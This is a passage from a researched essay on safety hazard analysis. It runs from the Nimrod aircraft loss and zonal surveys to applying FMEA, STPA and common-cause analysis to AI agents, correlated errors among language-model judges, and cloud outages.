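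The same contributor says that QinetiQ's 2007 hazard analysis of fuel system fires supported flying with these limits in place. A contributor to the longer thread about the crash, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, gives a less favourable account, reporting QinetiQ's conclusion as "tolerably safe" but with the risk not yet as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Another contributor there objects that Browne had told people an independent QinetiQ report declared the fuel system safe.

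These comments are anonymous, and some come from people with strong views about the case, so they are poor evidence of exactly what QinetiQ wrote. But the distinction they disagree about is real, since a tolerable risk may still not be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For a fleet with its hot pipes turned off, replacing worn fuel seals might be a reasonable further step. A minister who shortens "tolerable, with further work to do" to "safe" omits the obligation to do that work.

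### What QinetiQ found on other aircraft

Jones and Wilson base their guidance on QinetiQ's surveys of about a dozen types of military aircraft, including the Gazelle, Puma and Sea King helicopters, the Harrier and Tornado jets, the Tucano trainer, and larger aircraft such as the VC10 and the Sentinel.

Four problems with the condition of these aircraft came up consistently:

- Dirt and debris encouraged leaked fluid to accumulate.
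- Poorly maintained wiring was more likely to lose its insulation and spark.
- Pipes had too little clearance, so they could rub through and leak.
- Fluid and waste had leaked from toilets, which threatened people's health and the aircraft's structure.

The first three help explain why so many of the hazards ended in fire and explosion. A chafed pipe leaks fluid, debris traps it and a damaged wire ignites it. A mechanic who found only one of these defects might reasonably give it a low priority.

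A clean compartment can still be unsafe. For routine maintenance, the military scores each zone by how prone it is to accidental and environmental damage. Jones and Wilson warn that many zonal hazards come from poor design or from the way equipment fails, and are unrelated to the score. The Nimrod's duct, for example, would have been close to its fuel couplings however clean the bay was.

Some of these hazards may have developed after the manufacturers did their nearly empty zonal safety analyses (ZSAs). A manufacturer usually does its analysis when an aircraft is new, while QinetiQ's surveyors often saw one after decades of leaks and repairs. The owners may also have commissioned surveys for the aircraft they already had doubts about, so the findings don't show that the manufacturers missed most of the hazards.

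A simple, fair test would have two teams survey the same aircraft independently and a third compare their lists with the manufacturer's analysis and later incident reports. Shebl and her colleagues tested hospital FMEAs in roughly this way. The test would show how repeatable a zonal survey is and reduce dependence on the word of QinetiQ, which sells these surveys and advised on the safety case that Haddon-Cave condemned.

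Jones and Wilson claim that anyone who follows their process can be confident of having addressed the main criticisms of the Nimrod's ZHA. This is fair as a description of the procedure, which includes advice for each criticism. But the Nimrod team had a procedure too, and having one doesn't guarantee a good analysis.

### What the armed forces changed

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, a decision he welcomed in a statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009). The main changes were an independent authority for military airworthiness, which became the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), and a new structure of duty holders who answer personally for the risk to life. The ministry also promised a new approach to safety cases and a joint branch for investigating military air accidents. The Defence Secretary also discussed the ministry's relationship with industry when he presented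 the plans to the House of Commons (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

Each of these changes addresses a particular failure. A named duty holder has a personal reason to ask why an entry is still open, and an authority that the project team does not fund can reject a poor safety case. Neither change improves the survey, but the Nimrod's survey was not the weakest part of the process.

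The lessons have also gone into guidance. The British military manual on air system safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as its main example. ONR's *Safety cases*, the nuclear regulator's guidance for its inspectors, has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case, so the accident now influences how people assess reactors as well as aircraft. Such guidance is stronger evidence that organisations remember the accident than that their safety cases have improved.

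The most relevant safeguard for old aircraft is the ageing aircraft audit, which Jones and Wilson describe as it stood in 2016. The first audit is due 15 years after a type enters service, or halfway to its original retirement date if that is sooner, with repeats every ten years. The audits include a physical survey of the aircraft's condition and cover systems whose failure could affect another system, which is close to the definition of a zonal hazard. Jones and Wilson suggest using ZHA results to decide which systems to examine most closely.

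If the same rule had applied to the Nimrod MR2 from its introduction in 1979, its first audit would have been due by 1994 and its second by 2004. Both dates fall between the last of the three design changes and the accident. An auditor with a list of zonal hazards would have had good reason to inspect the dry bay, but would still have had to look behind the panel, record the gap in the insulation, and make sure someone closed it.

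## How far can the causes of AI failures be listed?

An FMEA starts from a list of parts, and an engineer can write one for an AI agent. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, plans a task, uses tools such as a file manager or a web browser, and decides from the results what to do next. The list would include the tools, the accounts that the agent can log in to, the databases that it reads, and the model itself. The model makes nearly all the decisions but takes up only one line on the list.

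### Why a trained model resists FMEA

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI models with a power grid. An engineer can divide the grid into generators, lines, transformers and breakers, find the failure rate of each, and combine the rates according to how the parts connect. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have not been able to divide them this way. The rows of the FMEA would therefore have to describe behaviour, such as "summarises a contract wrongly", and nobody could tell when the list was complete.

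The inputs are also open-ended. A relief valve responds to pressure, but a language model accepts any text, and the same action can be right for one request and harmful for another. In *Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip*, Chen, Dinh and colleagues (2022) describe a similar problem with ordinary software in nuclear control rooms, where a command can be hazardous purely because of its timing or context. They consider a detailed FMEA of such software inadequate, partly because its variables are so interdependent that analysts cannot predict the effects of a failure. Programmers wrote that software line by line, but a neural network gets its behaviour from training, so there are no written instructions for an analyst to check.

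Failure rates are no easier to obtain. A long run without a mistake sets only a loose upper limit on the failure rate, as it did for the fuel union. For an agent, even that limit applies only to the same version doing the same mix of work. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of simple tasks and 20% of complicated ones. If complicated tasks grow from 5% to 30% of its work, its overall failure rate rises from about 2% to 6.7%, even though the model is the same. A new version can change both rates, much as the Nimrod's modifications made its earlier flying hours poor evidence. Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that the usual calculations of mean time between failures are insufficient for AI.

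A model can also cause harm by doing a task well. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish hazards of incompetence, such as an invented fact, from hazards of competence, in which the system does something well that people did not want done. For example, a model that plans well but foresees side effects poorly might carry out an unsafe plan efficiently. An FMEA can miss such hazards because it starts from component failures, just as it can miss the hot valve beneath the fuel union, which is dangerous when it is working correctly.

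An analyst can still write a single row, "model gives a wrong command", and trace its effects without asking why the model gave that command. Zonal inspectors do much the same when they assume a pipe union may leak. But the row is useful only if the analyst knows which commands the model can give.

### A list drawn from 1,593 failures

Engineers can also build a list from past failures. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 397 records of agent failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. They sorted the records into 65 types, such as an agent misusing a tool or an outside service being unavailable.

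Li and colleagues then froze the list and tested it on 69 failures from 12 later studies, the most recent from September 2026. All but one fitted an existing type. The two hospital teams did much worse, overlooking the most commonly reported failure on their wards. However, the list is easier to fit because it includes catch-all categories for failures that nobody can classify more precisely. One of these holds 6.4% of the GitHub records. With only 69 test cases, the true share of new failures that would not fit could also be as high as 8%. Li and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

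An earlier list did much worse. Li and colleagues compared theirs with MAST, a set of 14 failure modes that other researchers published in 2025, and found that about 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. This is partly because MAST concentrates on how several agents work together, which it covers in more detail than their list does. Still, an engineer using MAST as a checklist for a single agent would have had no entry for many common faults.

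The list also depends on where people look. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub records but only 2.8% of those from research papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from papers. Programmers can easily see and report a failed connection, but a bad plan may leave less trace. These percentages are not failure rates, because they depend on what gets reported and nobody counted the tasks that went well.

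Even a recorded failure may be hard to classify. When a tool call fails, the agent may have supplied the wrong details, the service may have been down, or the service may have sent a garbled reply that the agent didn't check. Each calls for a different repair. Li and colleagues had a second person independently classify 150 of the GitHub failures. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement on the type of failure was 0.65, which is reasonable but leaves plenty of room for dispute.

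*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examines 900 records of three models working through ten scenarios. In some records, a model guessed when it could have used a tool. In others, it was distracted by irrelevant information, or reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong output. An engineer could add these failures to a checklist and test for them, but could not use the checklist to predict which task will go wrong next.

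### Severity scores for an agent's errors

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used severity ratings adapted from FMEA to decide which of an agent's problems people should review. They tested this on an early-stage agent for auditing company accounts. They created 120 sets of fictional financial documents, made a second version of 100 of them with one planted error each, and ran the agent on all 220. Monitoring software recorded anything unusual and rated the severity of each finding. Only the more severe findings went to a person.

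The software produced 10,453 findings and sent only 243 to people. Hidden computer files in the test had inflated the number of documents the software expected, and this quirk produced 220 of the 243, leaving 23 others. The software also could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones.

The agent had a more basic fault, which Boston and colleagues knew about in advance. It treated every document as an invoice, which hid the planted errors. The monitoring software produced 10,057 findings about this fault but rated each one as marginal, so it sent none to a person. Someone who looked at the total would have seen the problem immediately. Screening out the findings one by one resembles the mistake of dropping thousands of small contributions from a fault tree because each is below the threshold.

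Boston and colleagues argue that finding such basic faults is the main benefit of monitoring an agent early. Their results support this, but only if somebody reviews the marginal findings as a group. The test used severity alone because fictional documents could not show how often a fault would recur in real use or how much it would affect. Four of the five authors work for the company Reins AI, and the paper reports no data from agents in real use.

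### Sampling harms instead of listing them

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They propose to sample the possibilities systematically by adapting the probabilistic risk assessment that nuclear engineers use. Assessors work through four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society or nature it could affect.

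For each item, the assessors hold everything else fixed and ask what harm would become possible if that item reached the highest plausible level for the system. They write out the steps from the system to the harm, using fault trees where helpful, and rate the harm's severity and likelihood in broad bands. A spreadsheet then combines the ratings into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour breadth over depth, and say that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than a precise answer to the wrong one.

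This is a sensible response to an endless list, but the report card can include only the scenarios that somebody thought of. The totals are also very uncertain, because errors in the broad bands multiply from step to step, as they do in the nuclear fire calculation. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and try to narrow their differences. In 2025, the spreadsheet was still an early version in its first user tests, so it was too soon to know whether separate teams would reach similar results.

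### Starting from commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of component failures. It is based on STAMP, the approach to accidents that the MAA includes among its ways to identify hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
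2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

Engineers call a command a control action, and a control action is unsafe if it would lead to a hazard in a particular context. To find unsafe control actions, the analyst asks whether a hazard could arise from not giving the command, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applying it for the wrong length of time.

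*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur under the wrong circumstances even when everything in the system is operating properly. This makes STPA a better fit than FMEA for a model that causes harm by succeeding at its task.

### An agent that can delete files

Suppose an office uses an agent to tidy a shared folder. The agent can list, read, copy and delete files, and an employee tells it to remove the duplicates. The loss to prevent is the destruction of somebody's work. The hazard is that no usable copy of a needed file exists. For the command "delete a file", the analyst might find these unsafe control actions:

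| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The agent leaves a damaged duplicate in the folder, and a colleague later saves it over the good copy |
| The agent gives it | The agent deletes the only copy of a file |
| It comes in the wrong order | The agent deletes the original before it has finished making a copy |
| It lasts too long | The agent keeps deleting files after the employee has told it to stop |

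The analyst then asks why each of these might happen. The agent might delete the only copy of a file because another file has the same name but different contents. The list of files might be out of date. Or a colleague might edit one of two identical files just after the agent has compared them. In that last case, the comparison was correct, the file manager deleted the file that the agent specified, and the colleague did nothing wrong.

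These reasons lead to safety requirements. The file manager could block the deletion of any file that has changed since the agent last read it. It could also move deleted files to a holding folder for 30 days. Like the shield over the hot valve, the folder would help whatever the reason for the mistake, provided the agent cannot empty it.

An analyst doing an FMEA could also have written "deletes the wrong file". She would have been less likely to notice the danger of deleting the original too early, because the copying and the deletion are each correct on their own.

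### Does STPA shorten the list?

The office agent has four commands, so the analyst has only 16 questions to ask, whatever the employee might type. This is an advantage over listing every possible request.

The list grows again when an analyst considers the context. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes STPA as a process that enumerates unsafe control actions and then develops scenarios that could lead to them. If the safety of a command depends on four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a backup exists and whether the file is open, there are 16 possible contexts and 256 combinations to consider. The possible reasons for each unsafe action have no natural limit. In his demonstration, Mylius concentrated on one of 18 hazards and developed scenarios for only four unsafe control actions.

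The saving nearly disappears if the agent can use a command line, through which it can run almost any program. The diagram would then show a single command, "run a program", and the analyst would learn very little from the four questions and would have to list what the programs can do. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes a related difficulty with systems that learn by trial and error. The steps of STPA correspond clearly to engineered components, but analysts have to reinterpret them when a trained neural network gives the commands.

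STPA therefore moves the completeness problem more than it solves it. The analyst no longer has to list everything that could go wrong inside the model, but her diagram must include every command and every important source of information. If she doesn't know that the agent can empty the holding folder, she will trust the folder too much.

The evidence that STPA finds more hazards in AI systems is encouraging but limited. Mylius applied it to a scenario for which other researchers had sketched a safety case, and he identified technical, human and organisational causes that the sketch had not made explicit. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius did not have a second analyst repeat the work or use a different method. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He also cites a Google trial in which two engineers, working part-time for five months,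 found defects in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, although the figure is an estimate made in hindsight and the trial concerned the reliability of those services, not AI.

### Combining STPA with a fault tree

STPA does not provide probabilities, and Chen and colleagues add that it has no clear procedure for finding common cause failures. In *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020) explain that analysts often leave backup equipment out of their diagrams until the last stage. The analysts may then miss a fault that the main system and the backup share.

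Shorthill and colleagues address this by combining STPA with a fault tree. The analyst first draws a tree of hardware failures that shows all the backups, then uses STPA to find the software failures and adds them to the tree. Chen and colleagues tried this on an approximate model of a display system for reactor operators. Their first tree had 41 basic hardware failures and 26 branches left open for software. They looked for false information as well as unsafe commands, because a display can mislead an operator without issuing a command.

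An engineer could similarly draw a fault tree for the office agent, with "needed file lost" at the top and an AND gate joining a wrong deletion to a missing backup. The backup system's records might provide a failure rate for the backup. STPA would help her describe how a wrong deletion could happen, but she would still have no reliable estimate of how often the next version of the model would make one. She would also have to check that the agent could not damage the backup.

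### What developers' safety documents list

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company will take if a model reaches them. These frameworks therefore mainly list capabilities and threats, not the causes of failure.

Mylius examined frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI published in 2024 and 2025. Where the companies explained how they identified risks, they mentioned methods such as expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts. He found no description of a systematic method for identifying hazards, so an outsider could not tell how anyone had searched for threats beyond those listed.

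Wisakanto and colleagues argue more broadly that the frameworks' categories are too coarse, and that the frameworks concentrate on misuse and a few technical capabilities while neglecting how capabilities or systems might interact. They also object to the lack of numerical thresholds and to the companies' reliance on their own evaluations. Testing cannot fill all these gaps, because failing to make a model do something doesn't prove that it can't.

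Researchers have also proposed safety cases for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a safety case may define the setting too narrowly and so exclude some of the ways people will actually use the model. One false claim can also undermine the whole argument.

Mylius suggests using STPA to organise the safety case. The top claim would be that the system is safe to use in a given setting. The claims beneath it would be that the company has prevented each loss, then each hazard, and so on down to evidence about each possible reason for an unsafe command. This would make the safety case easier to update, because if somebody later gave the agent a new tool, the safety team could see which claims to review. It would not ensure that anybody acted on the safety case, as with the Nimrod, whose hazard log already contained the right hazard.

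Both critics are promoting their own methods, and a developer could reasonably answer that it makes sense to start with a short list of the worst threats. Mylius largely agrees. If a company has already identified a hazard that particularly worries it, he thinks it should focus on preventing that hazard before trying to cover everything. He also asks companies to publish their method of hazard analysis, which would take little effort and help outsiders judge what the analysis might have missed. Companies revise these frameworks, so his findings may not apply to the current versions.

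### Which failures can engineers list now?

Engineers can list the things around a model much more completely than they can list its behaviour:

| Kind of failure | Can engineers list the causes? |
|---|---|
| The agent has a permission that it does not need | Yes, by checking its settings |
| An outside service is unavailable or has changed | Yes, with an entry for each service |
| Private data goes to the wrong place | Mostly, if they know every route that the data can take |
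| A series of permitted commands causes harm | Only for short series |
| The model chooses the wrong command | Only as broad types |

The first three kinds matter. Of the GitHub failures that Li and colleagues linked to an agent carrying out its actions, 61% came from outside the agent, mostly from tools and services. An engineer can prepare for an unavailable service without understanding the model.

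Mylius hopes that language models can take over some of the work of STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool of this kind and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards found included a request to the model that the tool never logged, results attributed to different versions of the model without anyone noticing, and a report emailed before anyone had resolved its errors. Engineers can check for all of these without predicting what the model will write.

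Sequences of commands are harder to list than single commands. An agent with 20 tools can use them in 400 different two-step sequences and 8,000 three-step sequences, and a sequence may be harmful even if each step is harmless by itself. For example, an agent may have good reasons to read salary records and to send emails, but it should not email the salary records to a customer. The analyst can shorten the search by checking only pairs in which one tool reads private data and the other sends data out. If there are four of the first and three of the second, she has 12 pairs to check. She could still miss a longer route, such as the agent copying the records into a shared document and emailing that document the next day.

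A list of the broad types of wrong choices a model can make is useful for designing tests, but it cannot show that the tests are complete or that the next version will behave the same way. Limiting what a wrong choice can do is often easier. For example, the office could remove the agent's delete command and let it only move duplicates to the holding folder. The agent would still sometimes confuse two files, but employees would have 30 days to notice.

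## What could take the place of a zone in an AI system?

The office could also have a second model check each deletion before it happens. But if the second model is a copy of the first, it may confuse the same two files. This danger comes from what the models have in common, so running them on computers in different places would not remove it.

A group of parts that share a dependency could take the place of a zone. The dependency might be a base model (the trained model on which developers build their products), training data, a credential, a memory, a network or a cloud region. This is a proposal, as nobody appears to have published a zonal analysis of an AI system under that name.

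Nuclear engineers have a related idea, though. They distinguish the cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever allows one cause to affect several components. Bao and colleagues explain that components that share a coupling factor form a "common cause component group". In AI, the nearest work may be *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which applies a beta factor to three language models that vote on an answer.

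### Physical zones in a data centre

The computers that run AI have physical locations, so ordinary zones still work for fire, flooding and loss of power. Cloud companies already divide their equipment to limit the effects of such failures. A fault domain is a set of machines that a single fault could disable together, for example because they share a power supply or a network switch. An availability zone is larger, usually one or more data centres with their own power and cooling, and a cloud region contains several availability zones. A customer with working copies of a system in two availability zones should be able to keep it running if one zone is lost.

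On 20 October 2026, a "power event" disabled one of Google Cloud's three zones in London for about eight hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, and the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales went down. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the failure disrupted Revolut's services across Europe. ITPro quotes a payments executive who asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main supplier.

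The separation between zones can also fail. In May 2026, lightning disrupted the cooling in one of Microsoft's American regions, and rising temperatures forced equipment to shut down in two availability zones, causing a 22-hour outage. These details, reported in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), come from a vendor's outage tracker, not from Microsoft. If they are right, this was an ordinary physical hazard that crossed zones.

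### An outage with no place

A software fault unrelated to the machines' location caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. Computers find each other through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into a numerical address. The software that automatically updated the DNS entries for DynamoDB, an AWS database service, contained a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes run in a particular order. Heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the fault left DynamoDB's DNS entry for the Northern Virginia region empty.

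Programs could no longer find the database, even if it was working perfectly. Customers then had trouble starting new virtual machines and running programs on other AWS services that relied on DynamoDB (InfoQ, 2025). The database errors lasted just under three hours, but according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the whole event lasted more than 14 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps went down.

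An engineer could have inspected every building in the region without finding this hazard. Copies of a program in three availability zones would all have looked up the same empty entry. For this kind of failure, the "zone" is everything that relies on the same entry.

AI products belong to such groups too. A Microsoft outage on 12 and 13 November 2026 affected users in 74 countries and territories, according to CityNews. OpenAI and Anthropic reported problems with the connectors that link their products to Microsoft's services (Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026)). The cause is unclear. Khaleej Times reports that Microsoft traced the outage to an earlier network upgrade, while CityNews mentions a hidden processor and memory fault in Windows. Microsoft had not yet published its full investigation.

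### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

A shared dependency can be harder to see than a DNS entry. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

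Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight failed at once. The published test statistic implies that only about 126 joint failures would be expected if the versions failed independently.

Some of these shared failures involved students from different universities. Four programmers had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer because of rounding when the angles are nearly equal. Others had forgotten one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody.

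The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little work experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work. More generally, nobody can test for independence at the level aviation requires. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for ultra-reliable software. A failure rate of 10^-9 per hour means one failure in about 114,000 years, and a shared failure might be rarer still.

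*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To find out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

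Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures per million cases, from 387 for single programs to 131. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting for someone who would otherwise choose a single program carefully. One bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Another 27 programs never failed, so any group that includes two of them always has a correct majority. Such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 that had no failures.

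A shared base model makes voting less useful. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

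### Language models that make the same mistakes

The most important thing to know about a checking model is how often it will approve a wrong answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had recent GPT, Claude and Grok models choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they are always wrong on the same cases.

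Hossain and colleagues use this correlation, r, to estimate how many independent judges a group of n is worth:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, this gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4.

Correlated errors severely weaken a checker. Suppose two models are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second would miss 8% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, it would miss 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%. That corresponds to a beta factor of nearly 0.6, whereas *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for well-designed backup equipment.

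Choosing models from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within one. The errors of smaller models that anyone can download had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five of these to the six leading judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the smaller models were less accurate, and the vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

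*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger comparison, found a similar pattern among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Some of that excess would occur even between unrelated models, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. However, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company.

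The correlation between models depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, though several other models it compared were much more alike. An engineer therefore needs to measure the correlation on the kind of work the system will do.

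Even when models' errors are correlated, it may not be clear what the models share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models estimating unknown quantities had a correlation of 0.59. At that level, 30 estimates from different models would be worth only about 1.65 independent ones. Possible reasons include similar training text, features of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families.

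An average correlation can also hide the cases in which every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined 330 maths problems that 67 models had all attempted. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. No vote among the 67 models could have produced the expected answer to any of those 17 problems, although 17 is a small number of cases and some could be mistakes in the answer key.

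Voting can be worse than using one good model. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read web pages and list the official hazard statements for nine chemicals. On the chemicals with several statements, the best model made no mistakes in 70 runs, while the others failed in 7 of 69 and 30 of 70. They calculated a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2% for a majority vote, compared with at most 3.6% for the best model alone. Nine chemicals are too few to settle the question, and they assumed a range of values for the shared-cause fraction because they had not measured it.

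The actual vote did better than the calculation, failing only once in 90 runs, when one model did not respond. The other two then had to agree, but one had left out a statement. The rule that combines the answers is therefore a shared dependency too, and adding more models will not correct a fault in it.

### An assistant, a checker and a log

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to pay its suppliers. A checking model compares each payment with the company's supplier records and must approve it. A logging service keeps a history of the payments and alerts an employee if money goes to a bank account that is not in those records.

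The analyst begins by listing what each part relies on:

| Dependency | Assistant | Checking model | Logging service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Model A | Model A | None |
| Supplier records | Reads and updates them | Reads them | Reads them |
| Credential | Finance account | Its own account | Finance account |
| Cloud region | Region 1 | Region 1 | Region 1 |

Each row has an entry that at least two parts share, so the system has four groups. For each one, the analyst considers how a member could harm the others through the thing they share, and what would happen if that thing failed:

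- **Base model:** Wording in an invoice that misleads the assistant may mislead the checking model as well.
- **Supplier records:** If the assistant enters a false bank account, the other two parts will treat it as genuine.
- **Finance account:** Anyone who steals the credential can make a payment and then delete it from the log.
- **Cloud region:** An outage is fairly harmless if all three parts stop, but dangerous if the assistant keeps paying while the log is down.

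The danger in the last group is realistic. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* (2024) describes how a logging service and several others were disrupted because they relied, directly or indirectly, on one internal part of a data-streaming system. After an earlier outage, AWS (2021) explained that its monitoring and authorisation services ran on the same internal network. A fault in a shared network can both cause a problem and make it hard to diagnose.

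The analyst can now describe the hazard in the supplier records much as Jones and Wilson would describe one in an aircraft:

| Part of the entry | Description |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The supplier records may contain a false bank account, and all three parts rely on them |
| First cause | A forged email says that a supplier has changed banks, and the assistant updates the records |
| Second cause | A genuine invoice from that supplier falls due |
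| Accident sequence | The assistant proposes a payment to the false account, the checking model finds that it matches the records, the log raises no alert, and the money goes to a thief |
| Existing protection | The checking model and the alert, neither of which works if the records are wrong |
| Possible action | Remove the assistant's permission to change bank details, and have an employee telephone the supplier on a number already on file |

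The checking model and the logging service both work as intended, so an analyst who looked only for failures could miss their part in the hazard, just as with the hot valve beneath the fuel union. The telephone call would also catch a false account that a dishonest employee had entered, so the analyst doesn't need to list every way the records could become wrong.

### What a fault tree of the same system would show

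A fault tree for this system might have "money goes to a thief" at the top. Beneath it, an AND gate would join three events: the assistant proposes a false payment, the checking model approves it, and the alert does not stop it. Suppose that the assistant proposes a false payment once in 1,000, the checking model misses 8% of them, and the alert misses 10%. If the events are independent, the probability is:

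10^-3 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 8 × 10^-6 per payment

A company that makes 50,000 payments a year would lose money this way about once every two and a half years. But if the checking model shares the assistant's weaknesses and misses 60% of its mistakes, the probability rises to 6 × 10^-5 per payment, or three thefts a year.

Suppose that a tenth of the false payments come from a false entry in the supplier records. Those always get past both the checking model and the alert, so they add 10^-4. The other nine-tenths add 5.4 × 10^-5, and the total is about 1.5 × 10^-4, or nearly eight thefts a year.

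The tree is useful for deciding what to fix because, unlike the table of dependencies, it lets us compare the effects of different fixes. Replacing the checking model with an independent one that misses only 8% would reduce the total by about 30%, while keeping false entries out of the records would reduce it by about 65%.

An analyst could also have found the false record from the tree alone, if she knew that all three parts read the same records. She would enter the false record beneath all three branches, and it would appear as a minimal cut set with one event, as the controller did in the water tank. The table clearly shows that the parts share these records, while a diagram of only how a payment moves through the system might not.

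A stolen credential that lets someone delete the log would probably not appear in this tree, because the money has already gone by then. It would need a separate tree, headed "theft goes unnoticed". Examining shared dependencies also misses some hazards. For example, the assistant might pay the same genuine invoice twice, and the checking model might approve both payments because it looks at them one at a time. STPA would be better at finding that hazard, since it examines each command and its timing.

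### Where the comparison with zones breaks down

A copied error can arrive everywhere at full strength, whereas heat weakens with distance and fuel eventually runs out. Khaleej Times reports that the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update in July 2024. The update required 21 inputs from software that supplied only 20, and it crashed Windows computers regardless of how far apart they were.

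Updating machines at different times can partly replace physical distance as a way to keep one fault from reaching all of them. If a company sends an update to 1% of its machines and waits a day, it can stop before the other 99% fail. This works well for a crash, which people notice at once, but it would not help much if a new version of a checking model missed slightly more mistakes than the old one.

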